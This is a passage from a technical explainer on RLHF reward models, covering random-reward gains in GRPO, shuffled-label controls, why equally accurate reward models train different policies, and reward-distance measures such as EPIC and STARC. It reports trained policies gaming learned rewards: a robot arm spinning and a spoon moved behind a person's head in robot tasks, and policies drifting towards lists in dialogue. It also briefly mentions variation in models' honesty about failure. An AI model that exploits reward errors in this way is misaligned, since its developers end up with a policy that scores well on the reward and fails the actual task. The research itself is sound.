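| Any answer, with probability 50% | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box, as the instructions ask | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models gained little from the random reward or got worse. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the developers had gathered the models' training data, the correct reward clearly outperformed the others for Qwen too. The other rewards changed Qwen's score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

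GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so random rewards push some answers up and others down. If most of the rewarded answers are correct, so are most of the penalized ones, and each answer's average advantage is zero. The correctness of most rewarded answers therefore doesn't explain why random rewards help.

### Three explanations

Shao and colleagues point to clipping, GRPO's limit on how much an update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 50% to 60%, but only from 1% to 1.2%. They argue that this favors behaviors the model already has. They offered this as a hypothesis in their first version and present it as the explanation in the 2026 revision.

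One such habit is writing Python code to work through a problem, without being able to run it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers. Those answers were correct 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. After training on random rewards, the model wrote code in up to 96% of answers. The researchers got much of the gain without any training by making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python," which raised its accuracy by 15 points. The same opening lowered a Llama model's accuracy by 21.6 points. These results are good evidence that writing code accounts for much of the gain, whatever makes it more common.

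The evidence that clipping makes it more common is weaker. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Shao and colleagues found no reliable gain without clipping, but they also report that such runs vary a lot and sometimes improve by chance. Chen and colleagues add that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that it contributes at most about a seventeenth as much to an update as the rest does. That calculation is less persuasive than their runs, because the rest of the update points in a random direction each time and tends to cancel out. A much smaller contribution that always favors the same habits could still add up.

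A second explanation is that the model's training data already included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem. Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards produced no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly made its performance worse.

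They also found that the Qwen model does much worse on MATH-500 when problems come in the official chat format. Much of its apparent gain only brings it back to its accuracy without that format, and so has little to do with mathematics.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization inside the model. As the Qwen model was trained with rewards for wrong answers, it assigned higher probability to the correct MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the full text of the problems and answers. A Llama model assigned lower probability to both. The Qwen result is consistent with retrieving stored answers, but it is only indirect evidence about random rewards because the measurements come from training with rewards for wrong answers.

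Chen and colleagues offer a third explanation, the strength of the model. Suppose that c of the G answers in a group are correct. They define the damage from random rewards as the push toward correct answers that accurate rewards would have given, minus the push that the random ones give. On average, it is

$$\frac{c\,(G-c)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are, so a strong model loses less. In the experiments, a Llama model distilled from a stronger one improved, while a smaller Qwen model didn't improve as much.

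The formula helps explain why stronger models train more steadily, but not why they improve. The average damage equals the push from accurate rewards, c(G − c)/G, and cancels it exactly, so random rewards on average give correct answers no push. The Llama result also doesn't rule out memorization, since Chen and colleagues say that the Llama model's starting model and its teacher both show signs of having seen MATH-500.

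### The prompts and the starting model

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) show in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that the effect also depends on the prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on either 100 mathematics prompts or 10,000 general chat prompts. The model's mathematics scores improved with the mathematics prompts, but with the chat prompts they barely changed on one benchmark and fell on another.

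Training a version of OLMo 3 on 100 mathematics prompts had the opposite effect. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 86% to about 32%, while its general knowledge and instruction following scores changed by only 2 or 3 points. With 10,000 varied prompts, all three scores collapsed. Clay and colleagues conclude that random rewards on a narrow set of prompts strengthen whatever the model already tends to do there, right or wrong. That fits both models, but the two prompt sets differ in size as well as subject. A run with 10,000 mathematics prompts would show whether size or subject matters.

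Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, isolated the effect of the starting model. They took two checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly afterward, when it had begun training on more selective data. Each checkpoint generated answers to synthetic arithmetic problems, and the researchers assigned random rewards to the answers. They then trained both checkpoints on the same answers and rewards, with 16 runs for each combination.

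| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same data, so the quality of the answers can't fully explain the gains. Neither can memorized test answers, because the problems were synthetic. But the gains varied widely between runs. In the second row, one run gained 66.5 points, while the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. The fourth row is stronger evidence because its average gain is still nearly 12 points without the best run.

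Random rewards don't consistently improve later checkpoints. When Mao and colleagues let twelve of them generate their own answers during training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points for only three.

Another experiment replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens. When the prompts kept the instruction to solve a math problem, accuracy rose from 20.5% to as high as 68.5% in some runs. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. The prompts apparently need only specify what kind of task to attempt.

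None of the three explanations covers all of these results. Memorization probably matters on MATH-500, but some models also improve on problems they could not have memorized.

### What carries over to preference labels

The sizes of these gains probably don't carry over to reward models trained on shuffled preference labels. A policy can't learn to exploit a coin flip, because the same answer can get a different reward each time. These reward models give a particular answer the same score every time, so a policy can learn to produce whatever they happen to score highly. With enough shuffled labels, all answers would get almost equal scores. A KL-penalized policy would then stay close to the reference policy, but GRPO would magnify the small differences that remained.

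The problem of interpretation does carry over. A policy can improve on its starting model without learning anything from the labels, so equal improvement in two policies does not show that their labels are equally good. In the MATH-500 experiment, rewarding the most common answer gained 27.1 points and rewarding a wrong answer gained 24.1. The random reward produced most of either gain without any information about the answers, so the similarity of these two results does not show that the choice of reward hardly matters.

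### The shuffled-label control

A developer can test whether a policy depends on the labels by training two more policies on the same pairs, one with random labels and one with every label reversed. Everything else stays the same, including any training that imitates the preferred responses. Getting equal policies from two label sources does not show that the sources are interchangeable unless random or reversed labels give a worse policy.

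Suppose a policy trained on human labels beats a baseline 70% of the time, and one trained on AI labels beats it 69% of the time. If a policy trained on shuffled labels wins 52% of the time, both label sources improved the policy by about the same amount. If it wins 68%, the labels added only a point or two, so the comparison could hardly have revealed a difference between human and AI labels.

Shuffling and reversing the labels test different things. In Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, random rewards gave no reliable gain and reversed rewards did harm, so the reward clearly mattered. If shuffled labels worked as well as the originals but reversed labels did harm, the policy would depend on the labels, but the original labels would have added nothing to what training achieves without them.

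Li and colleagues recommend a similar control for offline reinforcement learning. They take the worst of the policies trained on zero, random and reversed rewards and compare it with the best achievable score:

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{J^*}{J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{reversed}})}$$

Here J is a policy's true return and J\* approximates the best possible return. If J\* is 100, the estimate is 5 when the worst policy scores 80, 1 when it scores 0, and infinite when it reaches J\*. A high estimate is a warning that the dataset can't be used to distinguish good labels from bad ones.

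*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) summarizes a study of label noise that shows why the control is useful. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, close to the 75.9% it reached with clean rewards. When they flipped 50%, the rewards contained no information and the model learned nothing. The similar scores at 40% are therefore evidence that training was robust to the errors, rather than independent of the rewards.

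The 2025 experiments with Flipping-Aware DPO come close to this control for preference data. Reversing 40% of the labels barely lowered ordinary DPO's win rate on UltraFeedback but made it collapse on HH_Golden. If two label sources trained equally good policies, the result would therefore be meaningful on HH_Golden but might mean very little on UltraFeedback. The reversals depended on features of the responses and left 60% of the labels intact, so fully shuffled labels could give a different result.

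The shuffled-label control would also help to interpret the success of Lee and colleagues' small AI labeller. If shuffled labels trained an equally good policy, the labeller's success would not be evidence that its labels were useful. But if shuffled labels produced a win rate near 50%, the labeller's labels must have been useful despite their low agreement with human labels.

One training run on shuffled labels isn't enough to tell whether the labels matter. Among Mao and colleagues' 16 runs with the same starting checkpoint and source of answers, one reached 80% while most gained little or nothing. A developer who trained only that one would wrongly conclude that the labels didn't matter.

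## Reward models with equal accuracy that train different policies

A reward model's accuracy on the labels doesn't determine the resulting policy, even when the labels matter. In the four-response example, the policy depended on which pair the reward model misordered. Real reward models can lead to different policies even if they rank every labelled pair the same way.

### Responses that the labels did not cover

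Optimization moves the policy toward responses that may be rare or absent in the labelled data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much reward models disagree after this shift. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then trained each model five times on the same preference labels, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

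At the largest size, the 25 reward models had nearly equal accuracy on held-out labels, averaging 71.4% for summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2% for helpful dialogue, with standard deviations below one percentage point. But given 16 summaries, two models ranked the same one highest 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 40% of the time if they didn't. With 64 summaries, the figures fell to 43% and 26%.

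These rates overstate the disagreement, because two reward models can pick different summaries that are about equally good. The scores are a better measure of its size. When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Models with a different pretraining seed gave the same summaries an average of 2.35, so about three quarters of the gain remained under their scoring, and the rest depended on which model did the picking.

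Reward models can score responses differently even when they share the same pretraining. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that shared a frozen Gemma-2B network and the same data, and differed only in their final layer. A constant shift between their scores would have been harmless, but the scores differed by more than that.

Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from the labelled data than best-of-n does. As Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies to summarize, the reward models' rankings of the new summaries increasingly diverged, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Fang and colleagues found that three of their reward models did about equally well with best-of-n, but with two of them, performance soon deteriorated under PPO.

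Averaging the scores of several reward models helps if their errors differ. In the summarization test with 64 candidates, the summaries picked by a single large reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models raised the win rate to 87.3% when they shared a pretraining seed and to 90.0% when they didn't.

Averaging reward models' scores can't remove an error that the models share. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning on the averaged scores, about half of the policy's responses were lists, and the same happened with three of the five individual models. The labels didn't favor lists, but several reward models extrapolated in that direction. Reward models can therefore agree and still be wrong, as labellers can if they all favor longer responses.

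### Features that only correlate with good behavior

Suppose a robot is learning to bring a spoon to a person's mouth, and every labelled clip shows the spoon in front of the face. Let d be the spoon's signed distance from the mouth, positive in front of it and negative behind it. The rewards −|d| and −d are equal whenever the spoon is in front of the mouth, so no label in the dataset can distinguish them. But −|d| is highest when the spoon reaches the mouth, while −d keeps rising as the spoon moves behind the person's head.

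In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each, with labels computed from the true reward. They found this error in a simulated feeding task, where the learned reward encouraged the robot to move the spoon toward the head and even behind it.

| Task | Reward-model accuracy | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
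|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

On all three tasks, the unsuccessful policy received a higher learned reward than the successful one, so poor optimization doesn't explain the failures.

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Faster movement correlated with slightly higher reward in the training data, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. Spinning produced speeds far outside the training data, where even a small weight gave a large reward. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the policy. This didn't help with feeding, because the reward model misused the spoon's position, which is relevant to the task.

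A reward model may also need information that the policy doesn't need. In another feeding experiment, policies succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model could observe the food, but only 4% when it couldn't. The reward model that couldn't observe the food rewarded bringing the spoon to the mouth, whether or not the food had fallen off. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food.

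When Tien and colleagues added Bradley–Terry errors to the labels, in some cases the policies performed far worse even though test accuracy was at least as high as with error-free labels. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5%. Random errors can evidently average out on pairs similar to the training data and still change how a reward model scores behavior that differs from it.

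The researchers tried penalizing policies for leaving the training data, but the policies exploited the penalty and did even worse. Collecting new labels during training is more promising. In the spoon example, a single comparison between a spoon at the mouth and a spoon behind the head would distinguish the two rewards.

### Scores that are too close together

A reward model can rank every response correctly, including unfamiliar ones, and still lead to a poor policy within a realistic training budget. Suppose response A is better than B, and B is better than C. The two reward models below both have 100% accuracy, and their scores cover the same range.

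| | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Variance for a policy that answers A or B | Variance for a policy that answers B or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.24 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.0001 |

The variance columns are for policies that give their two usual answers equally often and almost never give the third. Policy-gradient algorithms, which include PPO and GRPO, raise or lower a response's probability according to how far its score is above or below the policy's average. Model 1 gives A and B almost equal scores, so each update to the policy that answers A or B changes its probabilities very little. In an idealized calculation without a KL penalty, raising A's share from 50% to 90% takes 49 times as long with Model 1 as with Model 2. For the policy that answers B or C, Model 1 is better because it raises B's share 49 times as fast as Model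 2 does.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove general versions of these results. For a prompt x, they define the reward variance under a policy as

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

It measures how far apart the reward model scores the responses that the policy usually gives.

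Under Theorem 1, the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times lower, the minimum time is ten times longer. This minimum applies to raising the true reward as well as the reward model's scores.

Theorem 2 shows that for every starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes progress arbitrarily slow. There is also a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly but leads to fast progress, because it scores one good response much higher than everything else. Theorem 3 shows that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy, as in the table. Theorems 2 and 3 assume that each response has its own adjustable parameter, and all three theorems assume that training follows the exact gradient, which real training only estimates from samples.

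To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with each of six reward models, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. Five of the six were ordinary reward models. They made the sixth by moving the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order, so it was 100% accurate but had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the ordinary ones. Training with it raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training with an ordinary reward model worked better than training directly on the true reward, whose variance was 0.26.

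After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.40 with accuracy, and 0.94 with an average of the two. These figures come from only seven reward functions, one of which the researchers built to have perfect accuracy and low variance, so the negative correlation with accuracy isn't a general rule.

Accuracy becomes more important as training continues. With the ordinary reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. High variance doesn't help much if the scores are wrong. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own scores but not in the true reward.

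The optimizer also matters. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. GRPO's normalization would make Models 1 and 2 equivalent whenever a group contained only two kinds of response. Still, the best reward model varied between starting policies under GRPO, which suggests that low variance isn't the only reason for such differences.

### Errors that speed up learning

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that a reward model can even lead to faster progress because of a mistake. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all others have −1. The starting policy gives the best response 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time, so its average reward is −0.62. In the simplest case, the push toward each response is its probability times its advantage over this average:

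$$0.01 \times 1.62 \approx 0.016 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.20 \times 1.42 = 0.284$$

The push toward the mediocre response is about 18 times as strong as the push toward the best one. The policy learns to give the mediocre response first, and then progress nearly stops because the best response is rare and only slightly better than the new average. If a reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, only the best response is above average, and the policy moves directly toward it. The mistake lowers the reward model's accuracy but speeds up learning. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough at the start.

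A similar effect occurred when Qwen3-1.7B was trained to follow two instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only responses that followed both could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy at the start, both schemes usually worked.

Other errors hardly matter. A wrong score usually does no harm if it is below the policy's average score and the response isn't the best one, because training pushes the policy away from that response anyway. An error about a response the starting policy almost never gives also has little effect if training time is limited.

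The researchers used these results to revise the accuracy measure so that it ignores some harmless errors. They tested it with 13 reward models and four language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. The revised measure usually predicted the increase in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations were all below 0.4.

### Ten reward models and 90 comparisons

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well accuracy predicts the trained policy when the true reward is known. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect estimates of it, which gave 90 pairs.

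For each pair, they compared the gain from training on the estimate with the gain from training on the true reward:

$$\text{share of possible gain} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{estimate}}) - J(\pi_{\text{start}})}{J(\pi_{\text{true}}) - J(\pi_{\text{start}})}$$

Here J is a policy's average true reward. The researchers used two optimizers, best-of-1,280 and PPO without a KL penalty, on 2,733 prompts from the RewardBench benchmark.

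Accuracy and the share of possible gain had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if they are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated. More accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, but models with similar accuracy often produced very different ones.

The lower figure for PPO makes sense, because PPO can move the policy further from the reference policy. But the size of the difference is uncertain. In an additional comparison of KL penalties with the same ten reward models, Wen and colleagues got a correlation of 0.48 for PPO without a penalty, instead of 0.61. The correlation was 0.67 with a penalty weight of 0.05 and 0.63 with a weight of 0.10.

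They also calculated what to expect if a reward model's scores equalled the true reward plus independent random noise, with both normally distributed. Optimization then favors responses with lucky noise as well as good ones, so only part of the improvement in the reward model's scores is real. The researchers computed this part numerically, but it has a simple formula in terms of the accuracy a:

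$$\text{real share of the improvement} = \sin^2\big(180^\circ \times (a - 0.5)\big)$$

At 75% accuracy, half of the apparent improvement is real, compared with 35% at 70% accuracy and 65% at 80%. Two reward models with equal accuracy would lead to equally good policies if errors were this simple, but some pairs in the best-of-n experiment were far from the predicted curve. When one model served as the true reward, stronger optimization hardly ever lowered the true score, but when another did, it eventually lowered the score for nearly every estimate.

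Which responses a reward model misranked also mattered. Accuracy was most informative for PPO on pairs that compared a high-ranking response with a middling one, while comparisons between middling and low-ranking responses were more informative for best-of-n. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO moves the policy further toward high-ranking responses, so mistakes among those responses matter more. Surprisingly, measuring accuracy on the policy model's own responses was not consistently better than using the original RewardBench responses.

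The ten reward models were probably more alike than models from different developers, since they shared a starting network and most of their labels. When the researchers instead trained reward models on growing portions of the data, accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well than it did for models trained on the same data from different starting networks.

### When the less accurate reward model wins

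In some experiments, the most accurate reward model didn't lead to the best policy. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained T5 models to answer questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They saved each reward model at many stages of its training. The relevance model's accuracy, for example, ranged from 49% to 69% across these versions. The best policies came from moderately accurate versions.

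This is weak evidence that extra accuracy does harm. Three other reward models scored the policies, with accuracies of only 70% to 78%, hardly better than the best ones used in training. A policy that scored worse may have exploited the scoring models' errors less. Chen and colleagues also selected the best results from many combinations, and a wide range of moderately accurate models has more chances to produce a top result by luck than the single most accurate one. They acknowledge that they used one dataset, one family of language models and one reward-model architecture.

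Their explanation is that highly accurate reward models overfit, while moderately accurate ones give more suitable rewards. But the best-performing relevance model gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one, while the best-performing factuality model gave less variable rewards, so reward variance can't easily explain both results.

A newer experiment provides better evidence. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained Qwen3 models to judge pairs of stories by writing a verdict instead of a score. Some judges wrote their reasoning first, while others gave only the verdict. The judges then labelled new pairs of stories from the policy throughout its DPO training. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge supplied the reference labels and rated the finished policies.

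The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the answer-only judges led to policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average advantage was 126 Elo points. Five of the eight advantages were statistically distinguishable from zero, though the analysis does not account for variation between training runs.

The reference judge is an answer-only model, so it may share preferences with the answer-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues used a different, larger language model to compare stories from two of the matched settings, it preferred those from the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. High ratings also didn't guarantee varied writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best-rated version of an answer-only policy began with the same line.

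Comparing judges of the same type avoids the difference in format. The researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training. The version with 79.2% accuracy led to a better policy than the final version, which had 82.3%. Reward variance can't directly explain this, because DPO uses only the verdict on each pair. A more likely explanation is that the researchers measured accuracy on human-written stories but trained the policy on verdicts about its own writing. The experiment doesn't test that explanation or show how much the result would vary across repeated training runs.

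### When even the reward is the same

Two policies trained on the same reward can still differ. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) examines whether a model admits that it failed at a task, a behavior that an automatic check of the final answer doesn't reward. Across repeated training runs, the models' honesty about failure varied far more than their main abilities. Even with the random seed and data order fixed, tiny changes in numerical rounding were enough to change this behavior.

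Comparing two reward models therefore requires repeated training runs, as the shuffled-label control does, and the comparison should include behaviors the reward doesn't measure.

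## Measuring what a disagreement does to the policy

Training several policies from each label source is the most direct way to find out how a disagreement affects the policy, but it takes a lot of compute. Some measures need less compute and are still more closely related to the policy's behavior than a count of matching labels is. Some of these compare the reward functions behind the labels, while others test a reward model on a benchmark in the hope that its score predicts how well the trained policy will perform.

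### Distances between reward functions

A useful distance between two reward functions must first remove the differences that can't affect the policy. Subtracting one function from the other and measuring the size of the difference doesn't do this. Doubling every reward produces a large difference without changing how the function ranks policies. Two reward functions that are both close to zero have only a small difference, yet they can rank all policies in opposite orders.

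Gleave and colleagues did this in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) with a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first replaces each reward with a standard version:

$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\, r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma\, r(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here S, A and S′ are a state, an action and a next state picked at random and independently of each other. The formula is a form of potential shaping in which each state's credit is the average reward of a random step from it, plus a constant. Any two rewards that differ only by shaping have the same standard version. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over random steps and turns it into a distance:

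$$d_{\mathrm{EPIC}} = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Rescaling a reward doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the distance.

EPIC doesn't depend on how the environment works, which is convenient, but it therefore counts differences that matter only in other environments. Ines and Omar valued the outcomes of one action differently and still wanted the same policy in the simulator. Their EPIC distance can't be zero, because a distance of zero would guarantee that they wanted the same policy in every environment, and they wanted different actions on the real machine.

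Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances for one particular environment instead. (The name stands for Standardised Reward Comparison.) The first step removes both shaping and redistribution. One way to do this is to pick any fixed policy π, such as acting at random, and compute

$$c(r)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big] - V^{\pi}(s)$$

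where $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state s under π. The result is how much better action a is than what π does on average. Averaging over next states removes redistribution, and the two value terms remove shaping. The second step divides the standardized reward by its overall size, for example the square root of the sum of its squares. The third step measures how far apart the two results are.

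In the example with a short and a long route, the original and shaped rewards gave opposite labels on every pair of single steps. If π chooses between the routes at random, the start state has value 2.5 under both rewards. Both rewards then standardize to −0.5 for short, 0.5 for long and 0 for finish, so the STARC distance between them is zero.

### What a STARC distance guarantees

Suppose training on reward $r_2$ replaces policy $\pi_1$ with a policy $\pi_2$ that is at least as good under $r_2$. Write $J_1$ for a policy's expected return under the other reward, $r_1$. Skalse and colleagues prove that the loss under $r_1$ has an upper limit:

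$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\, d(r_1,r_2)$$

The term in brackets is the gap between the best and worst policies, and U is a constant that depends on the environment. A lower bound of the same form also holds with a smaller constant, so for any two rewards, some such change of policy loses at least that much. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both an upper and a lower bound of this form must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

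EPIC also limits how much a policy can lose, but the limit depends on the size of the individual rewards rather than the gap between the best and worst policies. If the rewards are in the hundreds and the best policy beats the worst by only one point, a guarantee of losing at most one point is useless because even the worst policy meets it.

The word "worst-case" matters a great deal, as the example of Mira, Tom and Lena shows. Each labeller's favorite response gets a reward of 3, and the next three get 2, 1 and 0. The table shows both losses under Mira's rewards, as a share of the reward gap between her favorite and least favorite responses.

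| Compared with Mira | Matching labels | STARC distance (maximum 2) | Loss if the optimizer picks the top response | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 3 of 6 | 1.26 | 0% | 89% |
| Lena | 5 of 6 | 0.63 | 33% | 56% |

Tom is twice as far from Mira as Lena is, although his labels would train the policy Mira wants and Lena's would not. This is because the STARC distance covers every change of policy that Tom would accept. For example, he is indifferent between a policy that answers A two thirds of the time and B otherwise and one that always answers D, but Mira would lose almost everything if the second replaced the first. A small STARC distance therefore limits the harm whatever the optimizer does, while a large one shows only that some change of policy would do harm.

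Another limitation is that the theorems prove the constants exist but don't show that they are close to 1, so a distance of 0.1 can't be read as a 10% loss.

To compute a STARC distance, a developer must be able to score any step with both rewards and sample what happens after each action. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, but the distance can be estimated in other environments. In practice, the developer compares reward models trained on the two sets of labels.

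Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments. The correlation with actual regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the matching version of STARC. Measuring size by absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, but one similar change lowered the correlation for EPIC's standardization to 0.052.

Estimates were rough in a larger environment, a simulated robot arm, though the distances were still in the right order. The estimated distance was 0.90 instead of 0 between two rewards that differed only by shaping, and 1.71 instead of 2 between two opposite rewards. Random errors would explain both, because they make any two rewards look less related than they are.

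For a language model that answers single prompts, removing shaping means subtracting each prompt's average score. Whether to also divide the scores by their scale depends on the optimizer, because the distance should remove exactly the differences that the optimizer ignores. A distance for training with a fixed KL penalty should therefore keep differences of scale, while one for GRPO should remove them prompt by prompt.

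### Choosing questions by their effect on behavior

The same idea can guide which labels to collect. Methods for choosing comparisons usually pick the one whose label would reveal the most about the reward, even though some facts about the reward have no effect on behavior.

Suppose a developer knows that A and B are the two best responses and that C and D are the two worst, but not the order within either pair. Asking about A and B reveals as much about the reward as asking about C and D. But if the optimizer picks the top response, only the answer about A and B can change which response it picks.

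Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, build this preference into the choice of question. Their method keeps a large sample of candidate rewards that fit the answers so far. The developer supplies a function f that measures how similarly two rewards behave, and the method asks the question Q that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[f(r_w, r_{w'})\big]\Big]$$

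Here q is the labeller's answer, and w and w′ are two candidate rewards drawn according to how plausible they are after that answer. In the example, f is 1 if two rewards have the same top response and 0 otherwise. Before any question, two randomly drawn candidates have the same top response 50% of the time. An error-free answer about A and B raises this to 100%, while an answer about C and D leaves it at 50%.

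Ellis and colleagues tried three versions of f. The first checks whether two rewards predict the same answers to comparisons, and the second uses EPIC. The third takes a set of trajectories and compares how often an agent that sometimes errs would choose each one under the two rewards. The comparisons or trajectories used to compute f can come from the setting where the developer will use the reward, even if people label examples from an easier setting.

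In one test of the new method, people answered questions about one model of robot arm feeding a patient, and the learned reward had to work for a different arm. In another, they answered questions about comments from a veterinary Reddit forum, and the reward had to judge comments about philosophy. A third test used artificial data with 15 features. In all three, the new method learned rewards that matched the true one better than the older method's did, by up to 85%, with the same number of questions. Matching f to the final test usually helped, but on the Reddit comments the first version did best even on the measure the third version targets.

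A program simulated all the answers, and the rewards had few unknowns, such as the right position for the spoon. The tests also didn't train policies on the learned reward. Skipping questions that don't affect behavior is another risk, because if A and B later become unavailable, the right choice will depend on the order of C and D.

### Benchmark scores and trained policies

Language-model developers mostly rely on benchmarks of reward-model accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the usual test. For most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to score the one good response above three bad ones, so guessing is right only 25% of the time. A small section has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well on these if the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the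 right answers, which a count of matching labels can't measure.

Scores predicted best-of-n results well. Across 113 reward models that each chose among 16 responses, their correlation with performance on seven other tests was 0.87. Scores predicted PPO results less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

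| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own family | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Three from that family, trained on flipped labels | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Two from that family, trained on different prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

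In the first group, a gap of almost 19 points between reward models shrank to 1.2 points between policies, and the best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest score. Flipped labels did serious damage in the worst case in the second group, so the reward did matter, and the first group's policies weren't alike because it was irrelevant. It seems that a reward model has to be good enough, but that further accuracy on this benchmark adds little. However, the figures are for the best version of each policy across several settings and stages of training, which probably made the policies look more alike than typical runs would.

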